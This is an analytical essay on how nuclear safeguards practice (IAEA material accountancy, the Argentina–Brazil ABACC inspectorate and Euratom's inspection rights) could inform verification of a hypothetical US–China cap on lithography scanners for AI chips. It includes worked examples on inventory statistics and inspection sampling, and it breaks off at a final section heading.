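# Verifying production caps between rivals: what nuclear safeguards could lend to a US–China lithography agreement

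## The difference between verifying abstention and verifying a cap

In arms control, verification means one party checking whether another is keeping its promise. Nuclear safeguards are the largest working example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines them as technical measures it uses to independently verify a state's legal commitment not to divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. That commitment is a form of abstention, a pledge to make or hold none of something. All but ten states are bound by it under non-proliferation treaties, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

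A cap is an agreed upper limit on something that both sides may lawfully make or hold. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) capped their ready-to-use nuclear weapons. Some writers on AI governance want international checks on the hardware behind AI, including the lithography scanner, the machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon. A US–China agreement that let both countries keep using scanners would be a cap, whereas nuclear safeguards were developed to verify abstention.

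If a treaty bans a machine altogether, an inspector can prove a breach by finding one and confirming what it is. Under a cap of 100, an inspector who finds one machine learns almost nothing about the total. To prove a breach, the inspector would have to show that 101 different machines existed at the same time.

Partial inspection widens the gap between verifying a ban and verifying a cap. Suppose a state holds ten machines more than the treaty permits, and inspectors have an even chance of finding any given machine. Under a ban, the state has only those ten machines, and the chance of finding at least one, which would prove a violation, is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. Under a cap of 100, the state has 110 machines, and inspectors will find about 55. If the state had kept to exactly 100, they would find 50 on average, but they would still find 55 or more about 18 per cent of the time by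 chance, so a count of 55 would not prove a violation.

Arms control specialists knew this well before anyone thought of applying it to chips. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, wrote just after a US–Soviet treaty had abolished intermediate-range missiles, and gave two reasons why a ban is easier to check. A single sighting is clear evidence. A ban also ends training, testing and repair, which could otherwise hide illegal weapons or support a breakout, meaning a fast move beyond the limit with capacity that the agreement left in place. Counting, they argued, can only suggest an excess, and a suspicious total may lead governments to doubt the count itself. (Their remedy was the tag, a hard-to-copy identifier that turns a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items.)

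### Correctness and completeness

The invented sum left out the list that inspectors usually have. Under safeguards, the state first declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors then have to establish the declaration's correctness, meaning that what the state declared is true, and its completeness, meaning that the state declared everything.

Both ideas appear in INFCIRC/153, the model text for the IAEA's agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states. Its second paragraph applies safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to weapons. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, in a paper on safeguards culture (VCDNP (2024)), splits this into complete coverage and non-diversion. A report to the agency's board by the IAEA (2013) uses the terms correctness and completeness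 instead. The agency must verify that declarations are both correct and complete, so that it can give credible assurance that no declared material has been diverted and that no undeclared activity exists.

The limit of zero in this arrangement applies only to nuclear material for weapons. States under safeguards may lawfully own nuclear material for other purposes, and many own a great deal of it. An inspector's routine work at a fuel plant is therefore to compare measurements with the operator's books, much as an auditor would, and the limit of zero matters only when the two don't match.

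Safeguards first focused on whether a state's declaration was correct, and the trouble came from failing to check whether it was complete. According to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021), the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that safeguards should test for completeness as well. Baker finds that the older system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although none of the programmes behind them produced a weapon. The stronger system that followed has no known major failure, though a secret plant that nobody has found would not appear in the record. An article in the IAEA's Bulletin adds that the agency cannot deal effectively with completeness unless the state co-operates closely, which is a lot to ask of a rival.

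Under a cap both tests still apply, but a state can fail one without exceeding the limit. If a state declares 95 scanners under a limit of 100 and inspectors find all 95 at their listed locations, the declaration is correct. If another eight are hidden in a warehouse, the declaration is incomplete and the state is three over the limit. If only three are hidden there, the declaration is still incomplete, but the state is within its cap. A hidden scanner is therefore a breach only if it puts the state over the cap or if the agreement makes failure to declare a violation in itself, whereas any hidden bomb breaches a pledge to have none.

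Total certainty is unobtainable, as the preface to *Verification* (Krass, 1985) puts it, so governments have to decide what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. A first nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas a hundred-and-first scanner barely changes it, so the parties to a cap would have to agree in advance how many extra machines would be significant.

### What a scanner does

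A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The scanner is essentially a projector. *Lithography principles*, by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the business, explains that the machine shines light through a patterned mask and its optics shrink the image onto the light-sensitive wafer, which then shifts slightly for the next copy. Each printing pass over a wafer is called an exposure. A finished chip needs 100 or more patterned layers, according to Brainport Eindhoven, which promotes ASML's home region. Factories use different machines for different layers, then cut the finished wafer into individual chips, or dies.

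How fine a pattern the machine can print depends mainly on its light. Engineers estimate the smallest feature with the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

Here NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and k₁ reflects how small the rest of the process can make features with those optics. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). Immersion DUV adds a layer of water between lens and wafer. According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, the water raises the NA, which could not otherwise exceed 1, to as much as 1.35. Dividing 193 nm by 1.35 gives 143 nm. ASML's *Light & lasers* puts the smallest features printed with this light at 38 nm, which implies a k₁ of about 0.27.

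Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Their NA is lower, at most 0.55, but the wavelength is so much shorter that dividing it by the NA gives about 25 nm, before k₁ shrinks it further. The light is very hard to make and handle. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to produce it, and the machines steer it with mirrors instead of lenses because nearly every material absorbs it. They cost $150 million to $400 million each, according to Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026).

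An older scanner can achieve some of this by multi-patterning, which splits a pattern too fine for a single exposure across several. SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, sold "7 nm" chips in 2022 without owning an EUV machine. Such names refer to a generation of technology, not to a measurement of the chip. The method is slow and wasteful. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does with EUV. They also cite an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with as few as 20 per cent of the chips usable.

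### Why scanners attract proposals for control

The main argument for using scanners as a control point is that few firms can build them. Only ASML makes EUV machines. For immersion DUV, the American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's share of shipments at 90 per cent, and Tom's Hardware gives it an estimated 98.7 per cent of the market. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, argues that such concentration at several points in the supply chain makes it feasible to monitor chip production. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let chip production continue under monitoring and lists EUV machines among the inputs to monitor. Scanners are also large and few, which makes them easier to track than millions of small chips.

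Two things weaken the case. First, immersion scanners serve ordinary industry as well as AI. The same machines make older 28 nm chips and the 7 nm chips that US export rules restrict, according to testimony to Congress from the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), and an inspector cannot tell which by looking at the machine. Second, ASML may face Chinese competitors. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese immersion scanner that reportedly reaches 7 nm by multi-patterning, though neither company involved has confirmed it and nobody has shown the machine in public. TrendForce (2025) relays reports of a Chinese EUV prototype. ASML's sales records would be an excellent check on its own machines but would not cover these.

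### Four things a cap can limit

"A cap on lithography" could mean at least four agreements, and each would give inspectors a different job. The limits in the table are invented.

| What the cap limits | Example of a limit | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A stock | 100 immersion scanners in the country | How many exist on a given day, at declared sites and anywhere else |
| A yearly output | One million AI dies a year | Everything that leaves the factories over twelve months |
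| The capacity to produce | Equipment for 50,000 advanced wafers a month | What the plant could do at full stretch, whatever it does now |
| The quality of the product | No chip above an agreed performance | What each item can do |

Published proposals already mix checks on output, quality and capacity. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting chip factories to confirm that they make no more than a set number of chips, or only authorised designs, so it covers output and quality. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors confirm that a factory has the manufacturing capacity its owner claims.

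A limit on one of the four does not determine the others. Fedasiuk and Torres put the theoretical ceiling of a common immersion scanner at 2.4 million wafer passes a year, and say that a 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which need doubling or quadrupling on such a machine. Suppose one scanner did all the printing, although real factories use simpler machines for the coarser layers. At 80 exposures per wafer, it would finish 30,000 wafers a year. If twelve layers were quadrupled, each wafer would need 116 exposures and the scanner would finish about 20,700. Output from the same scanner would therefore differ by almost a third, even before accounting for faulty dies.

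A quality limit bans everything above a certain grade, so it brings back the zero baseline for those higher grades, where the permitted amount is nil and one confirmed item proves a breach. The Dutch government, for example, has barred EUV exports to China since 2019. In June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV system could be operating in China, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. ASML denied it. One suspected machine was enough for a dispute between allies, whereas one more immersion scanner would go unnoticed in a country that lawfully owns several hundred. However, the Dutch rule binds exporters, and China has not pledged to go without EUV. A machine that Chinese engineers had built themselves would not break the rule, so an accuser would have to confirm where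 the machine came from as well as what it was.

### The test case: a US–China cap

No agreement between the United States and China limits scanners or chip production. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of that meeting, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no production limit and notes that Washington had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week.

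The United States currently restricts China's access to lithography equipment through export controls, which one side imposes on the other. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go further and stop both the sale and the servicing of immersion scanners in China. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. Neither the existing controls nor the bill gives China a right to inspect anything in the United States.

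Under the hypothetical agreement, by contrast, the United States and China would both keep running scanners and making chips within a limit they had accepted, and each would have the right to check the other. The agreement would start from an initial inventory, a verified count of what each side has on the first day. The simplest version caps the stock of scanners, and the other three kinds of cap are variations on it.

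A cap would leave in place nearly everything a cheater needs. According to the American Enterprise Institute, immersion scanners need specialist maintenance about every six months. In a country that had renounced the machines, an engineer arriving with spare parts would be a strong sign of cheating. In a country allowed to keep some, the same visit would be routine, and the engineer could then go on to an undeclared site. A cap would also make breakout easier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* raises the case of a country that joins, builds up a chip industry while a member, and then withdraws with its factories intact.

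Every safeguards technique that a lithography agreement could borrow ends in a comparison. An inspector who weighs a cylinder of uranium compares the result with the operator's books, which are a declaration. An inspector who counts missiles compares the total with a treaty limit. A laboratory that finds bomb-grade uranium in dust from a plant that should not have any compares the result with zero. A technique's success in Argentina or Iran may have depended on which kind of comparison it made. The question for each case is therefore whether the technique compares its finding with a declaration, a limit, or zero.

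## Argentina and Brazil: how ABACC checks that no material goes to weapons

Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and each had built an advanced nuclear industry. In 1991 they founded a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which has inspected both countries ever since. They kept enriching uranium, making fuel and running reactors, and promised only that none of the material would go to weapons.

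### Two treaties and two sets of inspectors

The two governments developed this arrangement over several years. Nuclear Engineering International lists a joint declaration at Ezeiza in November 1988 and a further statement in Buenos Aires in July 1990. At Foz do Iguaçu in November 1990, they created a common accounting system for nuclear material and began inspecting each other. The Bilateral Agreement of July 1991 set up ABACC, and in it both countries agreed not to test, use or make nuclear weapons.

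ABACC runs the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, which covers all nuclear material in all nuclear activities in both countries. Its special feature, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024*, is cross-inspection, in which Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. Each country nominates inspectors who work in its own nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions rather than keeping them as permanent staff. In 2024 it called on 28 of the 47 Argentines on its list and 27 of the 53 Brazilians. The countries also split the management evenly, with two members each on the governing commission and six each in the secretariat.

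ABACC may be independent of both governments, as its secretary, Marco Marzo (2025), says in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, but its Argentine inspectors return from inspections to jobs in Argentina's nuclear industry. Between rivals this is partly an advantage, because the person checking a Brazilian plant's records comes from the country with the most to lose if Brazil cheats. The drawback is that each side's engineers get a close look at the other's technology.

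Two neighbours could also agree to overlook each other's weapons programmes, so outsiders had reason to want their own check. In December 1991, the two countries and ABACC signed a second treaty, the Quadripartite Agreement, with the IAEA. It took effect in March 1994. The text published by the Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), requires the IAEA to verify the common system's findings, partly with its own measurements. ABACC and the IAEA sample the same randomly selected items, but each has to reach its own conclusion. A letter in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/435/Mod.3* (1999) confirms that the agreement also meets the safeguards requirement of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

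After three decades of mutual inspection between Argentina and Brazil, the IAEA still pays for its own inspections there, and it has not reduced them as much as ABACC would like. Marzo, who has an obvious interest in a larger role for ABACC, complains that the IAEA has never seriously discussed how to use regional inspectorates' findings in its own evaluations. By his figures, states covered by ABACC or by Euratom, its European counterpart, account for about 37 per cent of the IAEA's safeguards spending.

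### One material balance, step by step

Material accountancy is the core of the system. Each plant operator divides the plant into material balance areas, zones where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator keeps accounts for each area and periodically takes inventory. ABACC collects the reports, checks them and sends the IAEA monthly accounts of changes in inventory.

Imagine a plant that makes reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 4 per cent, meaning that 4 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. (All the plant's numbers here are invented.) It starts the year with a measured stock of 20,000 kg of uranium, the beginning physical inventory. During the year it receives 100,000 kg and ships 98,000 kg as finished fuel. According to the books, the plant should now hold:

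20,000 + 100,000 − 98,000 = 22,000 kg

This is the ending book inventory. If a supplier's weight for a shipment differs from the plant's own, the operator records the difference separately and adjusts the total. Assume that all the weights agreed. Staff then clean out the equipment, measure everything on site and find 21,850 kg, the ending physical inventory. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

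22,000 − 21,850 = 150 kg

Even a plant that has diverted nothing will almost never get exactly zero, because scales and laboratory analyses have small errors. Some uranium also stays behind in pipes and filters, where staff can only estimate it. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, these estimates are usually less certain than ordinary measurements. Inspectors therefore test whether 150 kg is more than such errors could explain.

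For that they need the uncertainty of the MUF, written σMUF, which combines the errors in all four quantities. Suppose each total has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent. That comes to 40 kg on the opening stock, 200 kg on receipts, 196 kg on shipments and 44 kg on the closing stock. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

σMUF = √(40² + 200² + 196² + 44²) ≈ 286 kg

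A MUF of 150 kg is about half the standard deviation of 286 kg, so measurement error can easily explain it. If inspectors accept a false alarm in one out of every 20 years with no diversion, they should query any MUF above 471 kg (1.645 × 286).

Now suppose the plant handles ten times as much uranium, with the same instruments and the same stock on site, and someone removes 1,875 kg over the year. At this enrichment, that is roughly the amount the IAEA wants to be able to detect.

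| | Smaller plant | Larger plant |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 20,000 kg | 20,000 kg |
| Receipts | 100,000 kg | 1,000,000 kg |
| Shipments | 98,000 kg | 998,000 kg |
| Ending book inventory | 22,000 kg | 22,000 kg |
| Uncertainty of the MUF (σMUF) | 286 kg | 2,826 kg |
| MUF that triggers a query | 471 kg | 4,649 kg |
| Chance of a query if 1,875 kg is missing | Almost 100% | About 16% |

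At the smaller plant the theft stands out. At the larger one it is well inside the measurement error, and the test would miss it about five times out of six. More weighing would not solve the problem, because part of the error is systematic. A scale that reads 0.2 per cent high does so every time, so the error grows in step with the amount weighed. (Random errors partly cancel out and grow more slowly.)

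A thief who relies on this does not falsify the records, and the missing uranium becomes part of the discrepancy. The IAEA glossary calls this method diversion into MUF. According to the glossary, the chance of detection is low where throughput is very large or measurement is poor, but two checks partly remedy this. Inspectors add up the MUF over successive periods, since honest errors should not keep falling in the same direction (although a biased scale can make them do so). They also check entries for waste and other losses, because an operator could inflate these to bring the MUF down to an acceptable level.

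The other way to steal is to take uranium and leave the records unchanged, so that some containers hold less than their labels state. Here the books balance perfectly, and only an inspector's own measurements can reveal the theft. The glossary gives a formula for how many containers to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Inspectors need to check N × (1 − β^(1/D)) containers, where N is the total number of containers, D is the number a thief would have to empty and β is the accepted risk of missing all the empty ones. Suppose a store has 500 drums, each holding 50 kg of uranium. A thief would have to empty 38 of them to take 1,875 kg. For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one empty drum, inspectors need to check 500 × (1 − 0.1^(1/38)), which rounds up to 30. A more careful thief would take 7.5 per cent from every drum. Inspectors could then detect the theft by checking any drum, but only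 with an instrument accurate enough to measure that loss.

In 2024, ABACC's inspectors made 1,581 non-destructive measurements, using portable instruments to examine nuclear material without taking a sample. They also collected 49 samples of material for laboratory analysis and audited plants' accounts 95 times.

The MUF test checks whether the difference between two figures, each of which may run to thousands of kilograms, is zero within measurement error. This zero is separate from the zero in the weapons pledge. The test does not require a ban, so the same method could check stocks held under a cap. Inspectors also do not have to find a weapon. Under the Quadripartite Agreement, their task is to detect diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and the IAEA's board can act if the agency cannot verify that no diversion took place.

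At most reactors, the fuel consists of separate assemblies that inspectors can count and identify. The glossary calls these reactors item facilities, and statistical MUF evaluation does not apply to them. A scanner is also an item, because it has a serial number and nobody can divert 0.2 per cent of it. A cap on the number of scanners held would avoid the problem of the larger fuel plant, but a cap on what passes through chip factories might not.

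### How much missing material matters, and how soon

The figure of 1,875 kg comes from the IAEA's significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a first bomb cannot be ruled out. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more). For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. At 4 per cent enrichment, 1,875 kg of uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235.

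A significant quantity is the amount of diverted material that inspectors aim to detect. Diverting half that much to a weapons programme would still break a state's pledge, although inspectors might well miss it.

Inspectors also have to detect a diversion in time for governments to respond. The IAEA's timeliness goals, which help determine how often inspectors visit, depend on how quickly a state could use the material in a bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that this period, called the conversion time, leaves out transport and the assembly of the bomb. The traditional goals are one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched and natural uranium. An annual stocktake at the invented fuel plant would roughly meet the one-year goal, but it would be far too slow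 at a plant handling separated plutonium.

At the end of 2024, Argentina and Brazil held 4,655 significant quantities of nuclear material under ABACC's supervision, 3.1 per cent more than a year before. The 2025 figure on ABACC's website is 4,780. The unit also counts material that would need enrichment or chemical separation before it could be used in a weapon, so the two countries do not have enough weapons-ready material for 4,780 bombs. All of the material is lawful, and the total can keep rising without breaking either treaty, because the limit of zero applies only to weapons.

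One significant quantity is now about 0.02 per cent of this stock. Nobody could detect a loss that small by measuring the two countries' entire holdings and comparing the totals. This is one reason inspectors draw up a separate balance for each plant and count fuel assemblies individually where they can.

### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

Measuring the same material again at every visit would be slow and, for spent fuel, sometimes impractical, so inspectors use containment and surveillance to rely on earlier measurements. An inspector measures a container, seals it and records the seal's identity. If the seal is intact at the next visit and camera footage shows that nobody moved the container, the earlier measurement still holds. Safeguards staff call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". ABACC applied 1,265 seals in 2024 and owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the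 two countries.

ABACC's largest job that year was checking the spent fuel that Brazil moved from its Angra 2 reactor into dry storage between April and September. Marzo notes that such fuel is difficult to access once it is in store, so inspectors needed a reliable record of what went in. ABACC kept inspectors at the site almost continuously and used unattended monitoring equipment for part of the work. This raised its inspection effort well above the previous year's.

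The Quadripartite Agreement requires ABACC to send the IAEA a special report without delay if containment has changed unexpectedly and someone could have removed material. A broken seal does not prove theft, but inspectors may have to measure everything behind it again. Equipment faults can also make remeasurement necessary, so the surveillance systems at four power reactors transmit their status to ABACC's headquarters, where staff can spot a fault before they lose track of the inventory.

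Inspectors also check the building. Before nuclear material enters a new plant, the state must describe the plant's purpose, layout and nominal capacity, and the route the material will take through it. ABACC and the IAEA use this description to decide where to measure and place cameras, and they visit to confirm that it is accurate. ABACC made 61 of these visits in 2024. The treaty also protects commercial secrets. A state can ask the IAEA to examine sensitive drawings on site instead of taking copies. It can also ask for a special accounting zone around a secret process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without seeing the process itself. Chip manufacturers would probably demand similar protections.

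The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants and stores with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and at least a week's notice elsewhere. The operator therefore knows when inspectors are coming. The invented fuel plant has 22,000 kg on site at the annual stocktake, but 100,000 kg enters it during the year, so an inspector who came only for the stocktake would see little of that flow. ABACC uses short-notice random inspections at conversion and fuel fabrication plants to check a sample of the flow at times the operator cannot predict. The treaty also lets the IAEA make some routine inspections without warning.

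ABACC made 112 inspections at 75 facilities in 2024, which took 543 inspector-days. Of the inspections, 48 were checks of physical inventories, 47 were interim or short-notice visits, and 17 were unannounced, 15 of them in Brazil. In 2025 ABACC made 119 inspections, again at 75 facilities.

The treaty limits how much routine inspection the IAEA may carry out. For a plant that handles low-enriched uranium, the limit is 100 inspector-days a year plus 0.4 days for each "effective kilogram", which is the weight of the uranium multiplied by the square of its enrichment. The smaller invented plant ships 98,000 kg at 4 per cent, or about 157 effective kilograms, so its limit is 163 days. The larger plant handles about ten times as much uranium and its accounts are much harder to check, but its limit is 739 days, only about four and a half times as high.

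ABACC found no evidence in 2024 that either country had broken its commitments. No diversion has been confirmed in decades, as one would expect if both countries were honest. But this record does not show how well the system would work against a determined attempt to cheat, because as far as anyone knows neither country has made one.

### Finding what nobody declared

Almost everything described so far tests correctness. On paper the Quadripartite Agreement also covers completeness, since both countries accepted safeguards on all nuclear material in all their nuclear activities, but its inspection rights are narrower. During routine inspections, IAEA staff may go only to agreed points in declared facilities and look at the relevant records. Going anywhere else requires a special inspection, which begins with consultations and needs the agreement of ABACC and the state concerned. If the state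 refuses, the dispute can go to the IAEA's board or to arbitration. The board can demand urgent action, but by then a state with something to hide would have had a warning.

The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept, to fill this gap. A state that accepts it has to report more, including nuclear research that involves no nuclear material and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors gain access to more places and can take environmental samples at locations they choose. These are traces, usually dust wiped from surfaces with a cloth, that reveal what people have processed there. ABACC collected 56 environmental samples in 2024, but sampling at declared plants cannot rule out an undeclared plant somewhere else. (Sampling matters most at enrichment plants, which have their own methods of inspection.)

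Argentina and Brazil long declined to sign an Additional Protocol. Brazil in particular has objected to taking on further duties while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, agreed to treat the Quadripartite Agreement as offering guarantees politically equivalent to the protocol's. This helps the two countries buy nuclear technology but gives inspectors no new right to enter buildings. Specialists from each country do visit the other's declared plants several times a month and may notice hints that an outsider would miss, though it is difficult to say how much this helps.

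This is the least encouraging part of the precedent for a lithography agreement. Argentina and Brazil were on good terms and had inspected each other for decades, yet they held back from the wider access needed to search for hidden facilities. The United States and China would need that access from the start. In August 2026 ABACC (2026) presented its model as a potential reference for other regions, but by Marzo's own account the agency grew out of trust-building and a strategic alliance between Argentina and Brazil, so inspection did not have to create that relationship by itself.

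### The submarine exception

The pledge to keep nuclear material out of weapons still allows its use in submarine reactors, which are military but not explosive. Brazil wants a nuclear-powered submarine, and both countries insisted on keeping naval propulsion available when they negotiated the 1991 treaties.

Under Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, a state that wants to use safeguarded material to power a vessel must tell the IAEA, through ABACC, and confirm that none of the material will go to weapons during that use. The state and the IAEA then agree on "special procedures", which replace normal safeguards only while the material is in that use. Normal safeguards resume when the material returns to another nuclear activity. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the material throughout, but the arrangement must not give it classified knowledge of the vessel or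 a right to approve the project.

The accounts can record this without showing a discrepancy. The treaty lists a shipment to a naval programme as an ordinary decrease in inventory, like an export, and material that comes back as an ordinary increase. If Brazil moved 500 kg of uranium into a submarine, the MUF would not change. Inspectors would know from the declaration how much uranium was meant to be on board, but for years they might have no way to measure it and little else to check the declaration against.

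No country has yet used such an arrangement, so Brazil and the IAEA have to work out the details. Marcelo Böhlke tried to anticipate the political and legal difficulties of the negotiation in a book based on his 2020 thesis for Brazil's foreign ministry. Talks began in 2022, and little public information was available about their progress by late 2026. The submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, according to *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026). The delay gives the negotiators more time, but they may need an agreement before 2038 because Article 13 also covers prototypes and Brazil plans to test the submarine's reactor on land first.

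A lithography agreement could have the same gap if either side ran some of its permitted scanners at closed military sites. Those scanners would count towards the cap, but inspectors would have to rely on the owner's count of them.

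## Euratom: checking civil material inside a state that has weapons

Inspectors from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) have worked in France for more than sixty years while the country has run a nuclear weapons programme. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded Euratom by treaty in 1957. The inspectors check civil nuclear material throughout the European Union, but French military material is outside their remit. The United Kingdom, which also has nuclear weapons, accepted the same inspections from 1973 to 2020.

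Euratom's founders feared an energy shortage and wanted to build a nuclear industry quickly. An article by a European Commission lawyer in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) gives two reasons why they added safeguards. The United States, then the largest supplier of nuclear material, would export it only for civilian use and wanted to be able to trace it. The safeguards were also meant to stop Germany from building a bomb. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came a decade later, Euratom's treaty does not distinguish between states with and without nuclear weapons.

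### The test in Article 77

Article 77 of the Euratom treaty (European Union, *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016) requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to satisfy itself that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". The users are the companies and laboratories that hold the material, so inspectors check whether each holder is using its material as it said it would.

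Euratom checks whether material is used as its user declared, which differs from checking whether anyone has made a weapon. Suppose a French company declares 10 kg of plutonium as fuel for a power reactor. If someone secretly sends the plutonium to a weapons laboratory, that is a diversion. If the company uses it for undeclared civil research, the wording of Article 77 covers that too, although nobody has made a weapon. But if the French state builds another bomb from plutonium it already holds for defence, no user has departed from a declaration and Euratom has nothing to report.

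The second half of Article 77 requires the Commission to check that users respect the conditions attached to material from foreign suppliers. Euratom has co-operation agreements with nine countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and operators mark material covered by these agreements with a code in their accounts. If a plant mixes 60 kg of uranium under Australian conditions with 40 kg under none, 60 per cent of the product falls under the Australian conditions. With the Commission's permission, an operator can also exchange the conditions on two equivalent quantities, so that the Australian conditions apply to an equal amount of similar uranium instead of the uranium that came from Australia. Supplier conditions therefore restrict some of the material in France to peaceful use, although France has made no general pledge to that effect.

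### Inspectors with a court behind them

Euratom's inspectors have stronger rights than IAEA inspectors have in Argentina and Brazil. Under Article 81, they have access "at all times" to all places, data and people they need for safeguards. The Commission consults a country once, before an inspector's first assignment there. National officials may accompany the inspector but may not cause delay. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission can ask the President of the EU's Court of Justice to order it, and the President must decide within three days. In urgent cases, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards.

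The Commission can also punish operators by issuing a warning, withdrawing financial or technical help, putting a company under outside administration for up to four months, or taking away its nuclear material. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the Commission has used these powers in eight cases. It put a German fuel company under administration in 1990 and gave warnings in the other seven. Four of the warnings went to British operators, including Sellafield's operator in 2006, and one went to a French operator at Cadarache. The Commission has therefore penalized operators of civil plants in countries with nuclear weapons, though only mildly.

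Under the IAEA's agreements, disputes go to arbitration instead, and nobody has ever brought a case. The *Nuclear Law Bulletin* article calls the lack of a court a major weakness of the IAEA system. That judgement is reasonable, though one might expect it from a Commission lawyer. A US–China agreement would probably have the same weakness, since it is hard to imagine either government letting a foreign judge order inspectors into its chip factories.

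Day-to-day checking resembles ABACC's, and most visits are announced. Across all of Euratom, inspectors carried out 82 inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021 with at most 48 hours' notice or none. Britain was still in the system in 2020, which may explain part of the drop. The inspectors concentrate on declared plants. According to the article, which relies here on a 1997 study, they do not routinely use techniques such as environmental sampling to look for undeclared ones.

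### The 2025 regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out operators' duties. It replaced a 2005 regulation, which a 2022 evaluation found had worked but was becoming less effective as technology changed. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) set out the revision, which EU governments approved in February 2025. The 2025 regulation took effect on 6 July, although some of its new reporting forms do not apply until October 2028.

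Operators of major new plants must now send the Commission a preliminary description as soon as they have settled the main design options, so that it can plan safeguards before construction. The full description is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The regulation also requires electronic reporting, covers the final disposal of waste and spent fuel, and sets lighter requirements for operators whose material would be of little use in a weapon.

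The 2023 memorandum proposed extending the rules to anyone who held or traded items other than nuclear material, if a co-operation agreement with a supplier country covered those items. The adopted regulation expressly excludes them. Operators still describe a plant's main equipment when they declare the plant, but their regular accounts cover only nuclear material. A lithography agreement would need regular accounts of machines, for which Euratom offers no model.

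### Where civil and military work meet

France has plants that serve both its power stations and its armed forces, so the regulation also needs rules for mixed sites. Those rules are in Article 39, which applies only to France.

| Material or plant in France | How the regulation applies |
|---|---|
| Civil material | Operators must account for all of it |
| Material or plant assigned to defence | Does not apply |
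| Material or plant that France may later assign to defence | Applies as far as the Commission and France agree |
| Plant that alternates between civil material and material that may go to defence | The operator describes the plant and accounts for civil material |
| Plant that handles civil and military material at the same time | As above, but France can withhold some details of the plant for national security |

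The operator therefore has to account for civil material even in a plant with secret areas, but this does not let inspectors work out how much material the plant holds in total. Suppose a plant has 1,000 kg of civil uranium and an unknown amount of military uranium of the same grade. If 10 kg of civil uranium went missing, the operator could replace it from the military stock. Inspectors would measure 1,000 kg and correctly conclude that the civil stock was complete. That is enough for Euratom, but it would not show whether the plant was within a limit on all its uranium.

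Civil and military scanners would be easier to keep separate than nuclear material, because with serial numbers an operator could not pass off a military machine as a missing civil one.

### Voluntary offers and the right to withdraw

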